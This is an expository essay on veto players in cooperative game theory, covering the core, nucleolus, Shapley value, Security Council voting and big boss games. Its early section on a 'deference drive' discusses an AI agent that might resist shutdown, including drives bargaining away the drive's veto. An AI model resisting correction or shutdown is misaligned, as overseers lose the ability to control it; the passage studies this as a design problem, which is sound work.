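# Veto players in cooperative game theory, their share of the core, and what this implies for a deference drive

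## Coalitions, vetoes and the question about deference

In cooperative game theory, a veto player is a participant without whom no group can achieve anything. The theory describes what groups of players can obtain by acting together and how they might divide it, while non-cooperative game theory models individual players' moves. Serrano (2007) explains the appeal of the more abstract cooperative approach in *Cooperative Games*, a survey of the field. A move-by-move model can show how the details of an interaction shape its result, but its predictions may change considerably when the details do. The cooperative approach leaves out the order of moves and the offers and replies, in the hope of reaching conclusions that do not depend on them.

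Vetoes are a natural subject for such a theory, since parliaments, company boards and international bodies all have them. They also bear on whether an AI system's disposition to accept human correction would be secure if that disposition had a veto over everything the system did.

### Coalitions and what they are worth

A coalitional game consists of a set of players and a number for each group of them. Each group is a coalition, and its number is its worth, meaning what its members can secure whatever the other players do. Manea (2017), in the MIT lecture notes *Cooperative Games*, gives a two-player example. The players can split a dollar if they agree on how. Otherwise, the first gets an amount p from elsewhere and the second gets q. So the first player alone has worth p, the second alone has worth q, and the pair has worth 1. If p is 30 cents and q is 20, cooperation creates an extra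 50 cents, and the description of the game doesn't settle who gets them.

A single number per coalition is enough only if utility is transferable, meaning that players can pass worth between them like money, with one player's loss equal to another's gain. Manea gives an example where this fails. Two people each own one unit of a good, and each person's satisfaction is the square root of the amount he holds. If each keeps his unit, their satisfactions add up to 2. If one gives his unit to the other, the total falls to about 1.41, because the second unit adds less satisfaction than the first. The pair has no fixed total to divide, so describing this kind of game requires a list of the combinations of satisfaction each coalition can reach.

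### Winning, blocking and deciding alone

Many decisions, such as a committee's vote on a motion, either succeed or fail. A simple game represents such a decision as a coalitional game in which every coalition has worth 1 (it wins) or 0 (it loses). Shapley (1954), in the RAND Corporation memorandum *Simple Games*, described these as games where each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent". Cintula and Kroupa (2013), in *Simple Games in Łukasiewicz Calculus and Their Cores*, add the two usual conditions, that a winning coalition still wins when it gains a member and that the coalition of all the players wins. Majority voting among three people satisfies both conditions, since any two or all three of them win and one alone loses.

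A veto player in a simple game is a player who belongs to every winning coalition. Three-person majority voting has none, because any voter can be outvoted by the other two. *The topology of simple games* (Valentiner and Volić, 2025) includes a game that does have one, with four players we can call Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. Ann and Bob win together, and so do Bob, Carol and Dan. Adding members to these two groups gives three more winning coalitions. Bob belongs to all five, so he is a veto player. Ann is not, since the other three can win without her.

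The term applies to games where a coalition's worth can take many values. In these games, a veto player is someone without whom every coalition is worth nothing. Manea's notes also include an example of this, in which a firm's profit depends on how many workers it hires and workers without the firm earn zero. The firm is a veto player, although the workers affect how much there is to share.

Bob has a veto, but unlike a dictator, he can't win alone. Valentiner and Volić define a dictator as a veto player who is also a "passer", a player whose presence is enough to make any coalition win. When a game has a dictator, the other players make no difference to the outcome, so there can be at most one. A game can have any number of veto players. If a decision needs unanimity, everyone is a veto player and, as long as there are at least two people, nobody is a dictator.

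The United Nations Security Council is the standard example of a voting body with veto players. It has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour and fails if any permanent member votes against it. If every member votes yes or no, a winning coalition therefore consists of all five permanent members and at least four of the ten others. Of the 32,768 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, 848 are winning. Weighted voting would produce the same winning coalitions if each permanent member had 7 votes, each other member had 1, and a decision needed 39. The five permanent members would have 35 votes together and need four more, and if one of them voted no, the other 14 members would have only 38.

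A vote in September 2026 shows how veto players can block a decision. The United States had drafted a resolution to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported that eleven members voted for it, two abstained, and Russia and China voted against. The two vetoes defeated the draft even though it had more than the nine votes required.

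A permanent member cannot pass a resolution alone. Russia's draft resolution on the war in Iran received four votes in favour, two against and nine abstentions, according to Dawn's *US vetoes Russian UNSC resolution on Iran war*. Two of the four votes in favour came from permanent members, Russia and China. The United States' vote against was enough to defeat the draft, but it would have failed without that veto because four votes are five short of the threshold. By blocking, a veto player obtains only the default outcome, which is whatever happens when no winning coalition agrees. In the September vote, the default was a panel without a renewed mandate. Russia and China could bring that about but, unlike a dictator, could not have replaced the text with a different one without help.

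The real Council departs from the simple game in two notable ways, one of which is abstention. A permanent member that dislikes a draft but doesn't want to block it can abstain, and the draft can still pass with nine votes from other members. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, an article on Council procedure, gives an extreme case. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed with the votes of France and the ten elected members, while the other four permanent members abstained. To fit this into a simple game, we have to count an abstaining permanent member as consenting. The fit is still rough, because an abstention lets a draft through without counting towards the nine votes it needs.

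The veto also doesn't apply to procedural questions. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that nine votes carry these decisions even when a permanent member votes no. The same state is therefore a veto player on some agenda items and an ordinary voter on others, and in the Council's early years its members disagreed about which items were procedural.

### What the core tests

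The core is one way to narrow down how the players will divide the total, which the coalitions' worths alone do not determine. It is the set of divisions that give every coalition at least what it could secure by itself. Francis Edgeworth proposed the idea for markets in 1881, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. If v(S) is the worth of coalition S and N is the set of all players, a division is in the core when all the players' shares add up to v(N) and, for every S, the shares of the members of S add up to at least v(S).

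The textbook chapter *The Core* gives an example in which an adventuring party divides the gains from a battle using the Shapley value, a rule that pays each player his average contribution when players join in random order. Two members get 350 and 450, or 800 together, but they could earn 900 without their companion Quinn. Because they would do better to leave, the division is outside the core, however fair the rule may be.

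In Manea's game of the dollar, the core contains every division that gives the first player at least 30 cents and the second at least 20, so the first player's share can be anything from 30 to 80 cents. If the players could instead get 60 and 50 cents on their own, no division of the dollar could give both of them that much, and the core would be empty.

The core can also be empty when no player can get anything alone. Serrano's example is three-person majority voting, where any two players can take a prize of 1. If all three agree to take a third each, two of them can do better by taking the whole prize and splitting it equally. The third, who now has nothing, can then offer one of them 0.6 to change sides and keep 0.4 for himself. No division is stable, because every pair would have to receive at least 1. The three pairs' shares would then add up to at least 3. That sum counts each player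 twice, so the prize would have to be at least 1.5, but it is only 1.

Veto players stop the cycling because no coalition can win without them. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) states the theorem that a simple game has an empty core if it has no veto player, and otherwise its core consists of the divisions that give everything to the veto players.

A division's membership of the core shows only that it is stable against groups leaving, not how people bargain. Serrano calls the core a prediction for settings where players can freely form any group, but the set of predicted divisions can be very wide. In the game of the dollar, if both outside amounts are zero, each player has a veto, since neither can get anything without the other. Every division of the dollar is then in the core, including those that give the first player all of it or none.

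Modelling the bargaining need not narrow this down. Manea points out that the definition of the core does not specify when coalitions form and break up or which agreements bind, and he describes a model by Motty Perry and Philip Reny (1994) that specifies both. Anyone may make a proposal at any time, a proposal binds once everyone in the coalition it names has accepted it, and players lose nothing by waiting. If the players' strategies depend only on the current state of the talks, every equilibrium of this game ends in a core division. But any core division can be the outcome, provided that the core is non-empty for the whole group and for every smaller group. The model therefore supports the core as a test of stability but does not single out one stable division.

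### A drive to defer

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, does not pose this problem because it does not know it can be switched off and could not prevent it. A more capable agent might know and be able to interfere, and many goals would give it a reason to, since an agent can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Thornley proves that, under some fairly innocuous-looking conditions, an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to keep it unpressed, and that a patient enough agent will accept a loss now in order to do so later. One hope is that training could instil a deference drive, a learned disposition not to resist correction or shutdown by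 the agent's overseers.

An agent with a deference drive would also have other drives, such as one to finish its current task. We can model the agent as a group of subagents, one for each drive, each with its own preferences. (Thornley also uses the word "subagents", but for further agents that an AI creates.) The subagents are players in a game, and the agent does whatever a winning coalition of them agrees on. This is a modelling assumption, and a system can have several drives without being well described by it. Within the model, we can give the deference drive a veto, so that the agent does nothing without that drive's consent.

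If a deference drive held a veto over what the agent does, would the veto make the drive strong, or would the other drives get it to give up the veto in a trade? The drive would seem strong, because no coalition could win without it. If it were the only veto player, then by the theorem on the core every stable division would give it everything. But the other players give up that share in return for its agreement. A permanent member of the Security Council, for instance, can get its way on one matter by agreeing to abstain on another. A deference drive might gain a lot by trading away its veto in the same way, and the agent would then resist shutdown after all.

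## Why the core gives everything to the veto players

The core gives the whole prize to the veto players, and it is empty when there are none. The proof of this theorem is short and helps in judging what it implies about a veto player's strength.

### The proof

Let the prize be 1, the worth of a winning coalition. Each player alone is also a coalition, worth at least 0, so nobody's share in a core division can be negative.

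Suppose a player, Carol, has no veto. Some coalition can then win without her, and in a core division its members must together receive at least 1. The whole prize is only 1, so they receive all of it and Carol gets zero. The same argument applies to every other player without a veto. If nobody has a veto, everybody must get zero, but the shares have to add up to 1, so the core is empty.

Now suppose there is at least one veto player, and take any division that gives the whole prize to the veto players, with no negative shares. Every winning coalition contains all the veto players, so its members already have the full prize of 1 between them. A losing coalition would get 0 on its own, and its members already have at least that. No coalition can gain by leaving, so the division is in the core.

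*A New Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Nonemptiness of the Core* (Abe, 2018) gives a longer but useful argument. In a core allocation, the members of any winning coalition must together hold the whole prize. If one of them has no veto, another winning coalition excludes that member, and its members must also hold the whole prize, so the prize must go entirely to players who belong to both coalitions. The same reasoning applies to every other winning coalition, so only the players who belong to all of them, the veto players, can have a share.

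Both arguments treat the prize as a fixed amount that players can split in any proportion, which is where they rely on transferable utility.

We can find the veto players by checking, for each player, whether all the others together would win, so we don't need to list the winning coalitions. If the others would lose, the player has a veto. No smaller coalition without that player could win either, because extra members never make a winning coalition lose. For the Security Council this takes 15 checks, one for each member.

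Fang, Li and colleagues (2015), in *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games*, apply the theorem to networks. Each player owns one link, and a coalition wins if its links form a route from a starting point to a destination. An owner has a veto if every route uses his link, so the core is non-empty only if the network has such a bottleneck. If it has exactly one, the bottleneck's owner gets the whole prize in the only core division, even if other links cost far more to build. If someone else then builds a second link beside the bottleneck, no link is indispensable and the core is empty.

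Changing a voting rule can create veto players. *The Core* describes a parliament with $100 million to divide among four parties, which have 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats. If a bill needs 51 votes, no party has a veto, because the largest party can pass a bill with any one of the others, and the other three can pass one without it. The core is therefore empty. If a bill needs 80 votes, it needs both of the two largest parties and at least one of the small ones. The two largest are now veto players, and every split of the $100 million between them is in the core. The small parties get nothing in these splits, even though every bill needs the support of at least one of them.

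### Four games with three players

Suppose Ann owns a painting that is worth nothing to her and 1 to either Bob or Carol. The prize is the gain from selling it to either buyer. *The Modified Nucleolus* (1996) uses a market with one seller and two buyers as an example of a game with a veto player. Ann and Carol can obtain the prize without Bob, so in the core they must together receive all of it, and Bob gets zero. Carol also gets zero, because Ann and Bob can obtain the prize without her. The core therefore contains only one division, in which Ann gets 1.

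No price below 1 is stable, because the buyer who misses out can offer more and still gain. If Bob buys the painting for 0.9, he gains 0.1 and Carol gains nothing. Carol could offer Ann 0.95, which would leave them both better off. At a price of 1, a higher bid would exceed what the painting is worth to the bidder.

Under a different rule, Ann and Bob must both agree, and Carol's agreement makes no difference. With three players, this is the only way for exactly two of them to have vetoes. Ann and Bob can win without Carol, so in the core they receive the whole prize between them. Neither can win without the other, so the core allows any split between them, from Ann getting everything to Ann getting nothing.

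Under unanimity, all three players have vetoes, and no group smaller than all three can win anything. Every division of the prize without negative shares is therefore in the core. One gives each player a third, and another gives Carol everything and Ann and Bob nothing, even though either of them could have blocked the agreement. Ann and Bob would gain nothing by leaving together, because they can't win without Carol.

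The theorem gives the prize to the veto players as a group. When there is more than one, as under unanimity, it doesn't guarantee any one of them a share. In the market for the painting, Ann received the whole prize in every core division. Once Bob also has a veto, her guaranteed share falls from 1 to 0, even though her own veto is unchanged.

Serrano's example showed that three-person majority rule has an empty core. The proof gives the same result more quickly. Any two players can win without the third, so each player would have to get zero.

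### How the nucleolus divides the prize

When the core contains many divisions, we need another principle to pick one. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division that makes the smallest coalition surplus as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. A coalition's surplus is what its members receive minus what they could secure by themselves. There is always exactly one such division, and it lies in the core whenever the core is non-empty (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2014, *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games*).

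Suppose the shares in the unanimity game are 0.5 for Ann, 0.3 for Bob and 0.2 for Carol. None of them could secure anything alone, so each player's surplus equals their share. Carol's is the smallest, so moving some of Ann's share to her raises the minimum. We can keep raising it until everyone has a third.

The same reasoning covers any simple game with k veto players. Because the nucleolus is in the core, the other players get zero. Every winning coalition contains all the veto players, so its surplus is zero however they split the prize. A coalition without any veto players gets nothing and could secure nothing, so its surplus is also zero. Only coalitions with some but not all of the veto players have a surplus that depends on the split. The smallest of these surpluses equals the smallest share that any veto player gets. The nucleolus makes this surplus as large as possible, which requires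 equal shares, so each veto player gets 1/k and a sole veto player gets everything.

In the Security Council, the nucleolus gives each permanent member a fifth and the other members nothing. Cintula and Kroupa identify the same division as a member of the Council's core. The shares are equal because the veto players are interchangeable in the list of winning coalitions. They remain equal even if one veto player needs a decision quickly and another can wait for years.

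The nucleolus also changes abruptly when the set of veto players changes. Kurz (2018), in *The Power of the Largest Player*, proves that the nucleolus of a simple game gives a player the whole prize if it is the sole veto player and at most half otherwise.

### How the Shapley value divides the prize

The Shapley value can give something to players without a veto. When the players in a simple game join a group one at a time, exactly one of them, the pivotal player, turns the group from losing to winning. A player's Shapley value is the fraction of all possible orders in which he is pivotal.

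Suppose a veto player needs any one of m partners to win. If the veto player arrives first, the next arrival is a partner, who makes the group win and is therefore pivotal. If the veto player arrives later, at least one partner is already there, so the veto player is pivotal. With m + 1 players in all, he arrives first in 1/(m + 1) of the possible orders, so his Shapley value is 1 − 1/(m + 1), or m/(m + 1). The partners are interchangeable, so they share the remaining 1/(m + 1) equally, and each gets 1/(m(m + 1)).

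In the market for the painting, m is 2, so the Shapley value gives Ann two thirds and Bob and Carol a sixth each. With nine buyers Ann would get 0.9, and with 99 she would get 0.99. As the number of possible partners grows, the Shapley value approaches the core allocation but never reaches it.

According to a theorem of Kurz, no player except a dictator can have a Shapley value above (n − 1)/n in a simple game with n players. Our veto player reaches that maximum, since n is m + 1 here. A player without a veto can reach it too. Suppose Ann can win alone, but Bob and Carol can also win together without her. Ann is then pivotal unless she arrives last, which happens in a third of the orders, so her Shapley value is again two thirds. In the market, she had a veto but could not win alone. A high Shapley value therefore doesn't show that a player can block anything. The core does distinguish the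 two games, since it gives Ann everything in the market and is empty in the new game.

With several veto players, the other players' combined share depends on how often all the veto players arrive before the group has enough partners. In the parliament with the 80-vote rule, a small party is pivotal only if it arrives third, right after both large parties. The large parties take the first two places in one-sixth of the orders, so the small parties share a sixth of the $100 million, or about $8.3 million each, and the large parties get about $41.7 million each.

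### The Security Council

To apply the Shapley value to the Council, we treat a resolution as a prize and count a permanent member's abstention as a veto. An elected member is pivotal when it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three. Felsenthal and Machover (2014), in *Voting Power in the UN Security Council*, also get 84 when they count the winning coalitions that would fail if a given elected member left.

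For each of the 84 groups, we need the chance that its eight members arrive first, in any order, and the elected member arrives next. The eight can arrive in 8! orders and the six members who come afterwards in 6! orders, out of 15! orders for the whole Council. The chance is therefore 8! × 6!/15!, or 1 in 45,045. An elected member's Shapley value is 84/45,045, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members have about 0.0186 between them, and the five permanent members share the remaining 0.9814 equally, so each has about 0.196.

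A permanent member's value is thus about 105 times an elected member's. *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*, a post on the mathematics blog Gonit Sora, gives the same ratio and compares the current Council with the one before 1965, which had six elected members and needed seven votes for a decision. Those six members together had 1.3 percent of the total value, or 0.22 percent each. Adding four seats raised the elected members' combined value but lowered the value of each seat.

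Felsenthal and Machover use the Banzhaf index, which gives a much smaller gap. It counts the winning coalitions that would lose if a given member left, weights them equally, and scales the members' counts to add up to 1. A permanent member is critical in this sense to all 848 winning coalitions and an elected member to 84, so their index values are about 0.167 and 0.017, a ratio of ten to one. The Shapley value gives a larger gap because it depends on the order in which members join. An elected member can be pivotal only in ninth place, while a permanent member can be pivotal in any place from ninth to fifteenth. A permanent member that joins last is always pivotal, which alone accounts for a fifteenth, or 0.067, of the total value.

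They also model the Council as it works in practice, where a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. They assume that a permanent member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, which they call debatable. The Banzhaf values are then 0.104 for a permanent member and 0.048 for an elected one, a ratio of only about two to one. A permanent member's share of the index is more than a third lower than in the model without abstention, but its power to block is the same. They measure blocking power separately, as the probability that a member could have stopped a passed resolution by voting differently. This probability is 1 for a permanent member in both models, and for an elected member it rises from about 0.10 without abstention to about 0.30 with it.

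### Why the answers differ

The table gives the results for the four three-player games, with shares in the order Ann, Bob, Carol.

| Rule | Veto players | Core | Nucleolus | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and either partner | Ann | only (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) |
| Ann and Bob | Ann, Bob | any split between Ann and Bob | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) |
| Unanimity | all three | any division | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
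| Majority | none | empty | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |

In a three-player game, every player has a veto under unanimity, and no player has one under majority rule. The nucleolus and the Shapley value still give each player a third of the prize under both rules, because the players are interchangeable. We therefore can't tell from a player's share under either solution whether that player has a veto.

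The disagreement in the market for the painting is about whether replaceable partners should get anything. In *On the Nucleolus as a Power Index*, Montero (2004) describes the Shapley value as an expected payoff, averaged over several possible outcomes, and the nucleolus as the most stable way to divide the prize. She also suggests reading the nucleolus as a set of prices that players charge for joining a coalition. Players who end up in the winning coalition more often than others are in excess demand, so their prices should rise at the others' expense. Prices stop changing when everyone with a positive price is in the winning coalition equally often, or when the players in less demand already charge nothing.

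We can apply this to Ann's market by starting with the Shapley values as prices, so Ann charges two thirds and Bob and Carol charge a sixth each. A winning coalition needs Ann and only one of the others. If no one pays for a partner they don't need, Ann is in every coalition, while Bob and Carol are each in half of them on average. Ann's price therefore rises and theirs fall. Ann remains in greater demand at every positive price, so the adjustment continues until Bob and Carol charge nothing.

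A player can help a coalition win and still get nothing in the core. A dummy is a player who never makes a difference to whether a coalition wins, and Bob and Carol are not dummies. Igarashi, Izsak and Elkind (2018), in *Cooperative Games with Bounded Dependency Degree*, prove that for every non-dummy there is some group that wins if both he and the veto player join but loses if only one of them does. The veto player thus depends on every non-dummy in some coalition, yet the core gives nothing to those without a veto. Some theorists regard this as a defect in a measure of power. Montero points out that a rule cannot both give zero only to dummies and always choose a division from the core.

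The core's result also depends on Bob and Carol competing with each other. Together they could leave Ann with nothing by refusing to buy. *The Modified Nucleolus* distinguishes a coalition's worth from its blocking power, the amount that players outside it cannot stop it from getting. Ann can secure nothing alone, so Bob and Carol have a blocking power of 1 as a pair, even though their worth is 0. The core's conditions compare shares only with worths. If Bob and Carol could commit to buying only as a pair, they would act as a second veto player, and every split between the pair and Ann would be in the core. Without that commitment, Ann can break up the pair by offering one of them slightly more than they would get from the joint deal.

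A core share of 1 therefore shows that a sole veto player is strong against partners who can replace and undercut one another. We can't infer the same about a veto player who faces another veto player, or partners who hold together. The nucleolus divides the prize evenly among k veto players when the core leaves the division open, but the resulting 1/k is not a minimum that each veto player can enforce. A Shapley value of two thirds means a player is pivotal in two thirds of the orders. It is a reasonable estimate of what he can expect before anyone knows which coalition will form, but the other players may have good reason to abandon a division based on it.

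Because of these differences, the Shapley value and the nucleolus can even disagree about whether a rule change makes a party stronger. In the parliament with the 51-vote rule, the largest party has no veto and a Shapley value of $50 million. Moving to 80 votes gives it a veto but lowers its Shapley value to about $41.7 million, because the second-largest party gains a veto too. Under the nucleolus, the largest party's share instead rises from $40 million to $50 million, and the other veto player also gets $50 million. The $40 million figure comes from applying Montero's result for a game with the same winning coalitions as the 51-vote parliament.

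A single veto player's measured power can vary just as widely between indices under a fixed rule. Kurz gives the example of a community association whose four owners have 50, 26, 15 and 9 percent of the votes and decide by a two-thirds majority. Only the largest owner has a veto, and can block every proposal whichever index we choose. The nucleolus gives that owner the whole prize, the Shapley value gives seven twelfths and the Banzhaf index gives a half. The Public Good index, which counts only winning coalitions that have no members to spare, gives 0.4.

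### Stable games as combinations of vetoes

Veto players also help to explain stability in games where coalitions can have any worth and nobody has a veto over the whole game. *Decomposition of Games with Non-empty Core into Veto-Controlled Simple Games* (Derks, 1987) shows how to write such a game as a positive combination of simple games that each have at least one veto player, provided that no coalition has a negative worth and the core is non-empty. Each simple game has a prize of some positive size, and a coalition's worth in the original game is the total of the prizes it can win.

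Abe works through an example of such a decomposition. Each player alone is worth 0. Ann and Bob together are worth 6, Ann and Carol 5, Bob and Carol 4, and all three 9. One core division gives Ann 5, Bob 3 and Carol 1. Each pair receives at least its worth, since Ann and Bob get 8, Ann and Carol get 6, and Bob and Carol get 4.

The method starts from that division and assigns each coalition's worth to its members one at a time, giving no member more than their share. It first assigns Ann up to 5 of the worth of each coalition she belongs to. This covers the full worth of her coalition with Carol and leaves 1 of the 6 that her coalition with Bob is worth. The method then assigns Bob up to 3 of what remains in each of his coalitions, and Carol up to 1 of what remains in each of hers. Nothing remains at the end, because in a core division the members' shares always add up to at least their coalition's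 worth.

After we combine the pieces that have the same winning coalitions, the game consists of three prizes:

- a prize of 5 that Ann can win with either of the others
- a prize of 1 that Bob can win with either of the others
- a prize of 3 that Bob and Carol can win only if both take part

Ann and Bob together can win the prizes of 5 and 1, so their worth is 6. Ann and Carol can win only the 5. Bob and Carol can win the 1 and the 3, so their worth is 4. All three players together can win every prize. By the core theorem, Ann must get all of the 5 and Bob all of the 1, while Bob and Carol can split the 3 as they like. If Bob takes 2 of it and Carol takes 1, we get the division we started from.

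Conversely, if we take a core division of each component and add up what each player gets, the result is in the core of the combined game. This is because a coalition that gets at least as much as it could get alone in each component also does so in total. But one decomposition may not produce the whole core. In this example, giving each player 3 is also stable, since every pair would have 6, but the decomposition above always gives Ann 5. Starting the method from the equal division would produce a different set of prizes.

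Abe uses "simple game" more loosely than Cintula and Kroupa do. Under Abe's definition, a winning coalition can become a losing one when it gains a member, provided that the coalition of all the players wins. The three components in this example also satisfy the stricter definition. Abe cites a 1990 theorem by Yves Sprumont about games where players are worth nothing alone. Such a game can be decomposed into components that satisfy the stricter definition exactly when there is a way to divide every coalition's worth so that no member's share falls when the coalition grows. This condition is stronger than having a non-empty core.

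None of the three players has a veto in the original game, since any two of them can earn something without the third. They have vetoes only over the component prizes, which are a mathematical device and need not correspond to anything the players bargain over. The result shows that we can account for a stable division by treating each part of the total as a prize that goes to someone who is needed to win it. It does not imply that every stable arrangement contains a hidden veto player who takes everything. In three-person majority rule, we cannot account for any division this way, because the core is empty.

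## Veto players when other players also contribute

In a simple game, a player without a veto gets nothing in the core, because the others can win without him. In most joint work, though, a group that loses a member achieves less, even if it can carry on. When a coalition's worth can take intermediate values, players without a veto can earn a share in the core, so a sole veto player need not get everything.

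### A ceiling on every share

A player's marginal contribution is how much the group's worth would fall if that player left. For player i, it is M_i = v(N) − v(N∖i), where v(N) is the worth of the whole group and v(N∖i) is the worth of the group without i.

No core division gives player i more than v(N) − v(N∖i), the amount the total would fall if i left. The shares add up to v(N), and the other players must together receive at least v(N∖i) because they could secure that much without i. By the same argument, a group's combined share can't exceed what the total would lose if the whole group left.

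Suppose the total is 1 and the others can secure 0.7 without Ann. Ann gets at most 0.3 in the core. If she insisted on 0.35, the others would have only 0.65 and would do better on their own. Her maximum rises as she becomes harder to replace. It is 0.9 if the others can secure only 0.1, and 1 if they can secure nothing, which is when she has a veto. The same limit would apply to a deference drive if the other drives could achieve 0.7 of the agent's total without it.

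In a simple game, a player's marginal contribution is 1 if they have a veto and 0 otherwise, so the bound explains why players without vetoes get nothing. It doesn't guarantee anyone a share, or even that the core contains any division. If any two of three players can secure 0.7 and all three together can secure 1, each player can get at most 0.3 in the core. These maximums add up to 0.9, which is less than the total, so the core is empty.

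### One boss and two contributors

Suppose Ann owns a bakery where Bob and Carol can work. Ann makes a profit of 20 a day alone, 70 with Bob, 60 with Carol and 90 with both. Bob and Carol make nothing without her, so she is a veto player. Bob's marginal contribution is 90 − 60 = 30, and Carol's is 90 − 70 = 20.

The bakery is a big boss game, a type of game that Muto and three colleagues introduced in 1988. Guardiola and Meca (2025), in *The Shapley value and the strength of weak players*, give three conditions for one:

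- A coalition's worth never falls when it gains a member.
- One player, the big boss, has a veto.
- If any group of the other players leaves, the total falls by at least the sum of their marginal contributions.

In symbols, the last condition is that v(N) − v(S) ≥ Σ M_i for every coalition S that contains the boss, where the sum covers the players outside S. In the bakery, profit falls by 70 if Bob and Carol both leave, which is more than 30 + 20. The condition holds because Bob and Carol can partly replace each other, so losing one matters less while the other remains.

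In the core of a big boss game, each player other than the boss (a "weak player") can get anything from zero to their marginal contribution, and the boss gets the rest. Bob can get from 0 to 30 and Carol from 0 to 20, so Ann, the boss, gets between 40 and 90.

We already know that no stable division can go outside these limits. Every division within them is also stable. Any coalition that includes Ann receives the total minus the absent players' shares. Each absent player's share is no larger than that player's marginal contribution, so by the last condition the coalition receives at least its worth. A coalition without Ann could secure nothing, so it has no reason to leave either.

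Ann gets at least 40 in the core, twice what she can make alone. If she got only 35, Bob and Carol would share 55, so at least one of them would be above their ceiling and Ann could do better by working with only the other one. Her guaranteed 40 is less than half the profit, even though she is the only veto player.

The nucleolus of a big boss game gives each weak player half of their marginal contribution, so Bob gets 15, Carol gets 10 and Ann gets the remaining 65. Bob's surplus when he is alone is his share, and the surplus of Ann and Carol together is 30 minus his share, so the smaller of the two is largest when Bob gets 15. The same reasoning gives Carol 10. Every other coalition's surplus is at least a sum of surpluses like these, so the other coalitions don't change the answer.

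The Shapley value gives the workers more. Bob adds 50 if he arrives when only Ann is there, 30 if he arrives last, and nothing if he arrives before Ann. His average over the six possible orders is 18.3 and Carol's is 13.3, which leaves 58.3 for Ann. According to Guardiola and Meca, the boss's Shapley value is lower than her nucleolus share unless the game is convex, meaning that a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. The bakery game isn't convex, because Bob adds less once Carol is there.

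A boss's partners may have Shapley values above their ceilings, as the buyers do in the market for Ann's painting. Guardiola and Meca therefore propose a compromise that always stays in the core. It is the division closest to the Shapley value among those that give every weak player the same percentage of their marginal contribution. In the bakery that percentage is about 63, compared with 50 under the nucleolus.

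Bob and Carol could also do better by bargaining as one player. Their joint marginal contribution is 70, so the nucleolus would give them 35 together, up from 25. The core would then guarantee Ann only the 20 she can make alone.

### Several vetoes, and partners who need each other

Suppose Dan owns the bakery's building, and nobody can bake there without his consent. Ann and Dan now both have vetoes. This is a clan game. *Least cores in energy community games* (Bigi, Fioriti and colleagues, 2025) defines a clan game much like a big boss game, except that a group of veto players, the clan, replaces the boss. A big boss game is a clan game whose clan has one member.

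Bob can still get up to 30 and Carol up to 20, and Ann and Dan together get between 40 and 90. But the core no longer guarantees Ann anything, because she can't make a profit without Dan. Her nucleolus share falls from 65 to 32.5, although she contributes the same as before.

The condition on marginal contributions can fail when partners need each other. Bigi and colleagues study energy communities, in which households and firms share electricity and an aggregator manages the exchanges. The aggregator is a veto player because nobody can share energy without it. In a simple version of their model, a coalition's worth is the energy its members can exchange, which is the smaller of what its producers can supply and what its consumers can use.

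In a community of two producers and two consumers, each can exchange one unit through an aggregator. The community's worth is 2, and losing any one of the four would reduce it by 1. So none of the four can receive more than 1, and they can't all receive 1, because that would require a total of 4. A producer and a consumer who leave together also reduce the worth by only 1, so their combined share can't exceed 1. One stable division gives the aggregator everything. Another gives each of the four 0.5 and the aggregator nothing. The aggregator can't improve on this second division, because any producer and consumer it worked with already receive the full worth of their exchange.

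With at least two producers, at least two consumers and no joining fees, the aggregator in this model is a big boss only if one side has enough spare capacity that losing any single member of that side leaves the total unchanged.

*A bargaining procedure leading to the serial rule* (Arin, Feltkamp and Montero, 2015) uses a broader category, veto-rich games, which includes all these games. A veto-rich game has at least one veto player and at least one division that gives every player what they could secure alone. If no coalition has a negative worth, the core is non-empty exactly when no coalition is worth more than the whole group. Giving everything to one veto player is then stable, because every coalition worth anything includes that player.

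A joining fee can make a smaller coalition worth more than the full one. In an example from Bigi and colleagues, three producers can supply 1, 2 and 3 units, and one consumer can use 5.5. If each of the four users must pay a fee of 0.6, the full community is worth 5.5 − 2.4 = 3.1. Without the smallest producer, it exchanges only 5 units but saves a fee, and is worth 5 − 1.8 = 3.2. The core is therefore empty, even though the aggregator and the consumer are both veto players.

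### The serial rule

Javier Arin and Vincent Feltkamp's serial rule picks one division in any veto-rich game with a non-empty core, if no coalition has a negative worth. For each player, it uses the highest worth any coalition can reach without that player. The group needs the player to exceed this level, so we can think of the player as having a veto over the part of the total above it. The rule divides each part of the total equally among the players who have a veto over it.

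In the bakery, the highest worth without Ann is 0, without Bob it is 60, and without Carol it is 70. The rule therefore divides the 90 into three parts:

- Ann gets all of the first 60.
- Ann and Bob get 5 each from the next 10.
- Ann, Bob and Carol get about 6.7 each from the last 20.

Bob has a veto over the top 30, which is his marginal contribution. In general, let d_i be the highest worth that any coalition without player i can reach. We number the players from the lowest d to the highest and set d_{n+1} equal to v(N). Player l then receives the sum of (d_{i+1} − d_i)/i for all i from l to n.

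The rule gives Ann more than the other divisions we have considered, all of which are in the bakery's core.

| Division | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleolus | 65 | 15 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 58.3 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
| Guardiola and Meca's compromise | 58.4 | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Serial rule | 71.7 | 11.7 | 6.7 |

The serial rule also works outside big boss games. Arin and colleagues give an example in which a veto player can secure 50 with one partner, 10 with the other, and 80 with both. The partners' marginal contributions are 70 and 30, which add up to more than the 80 available. The rule gives the veto player 40, the stronger partner 30 and the weaker one 10.

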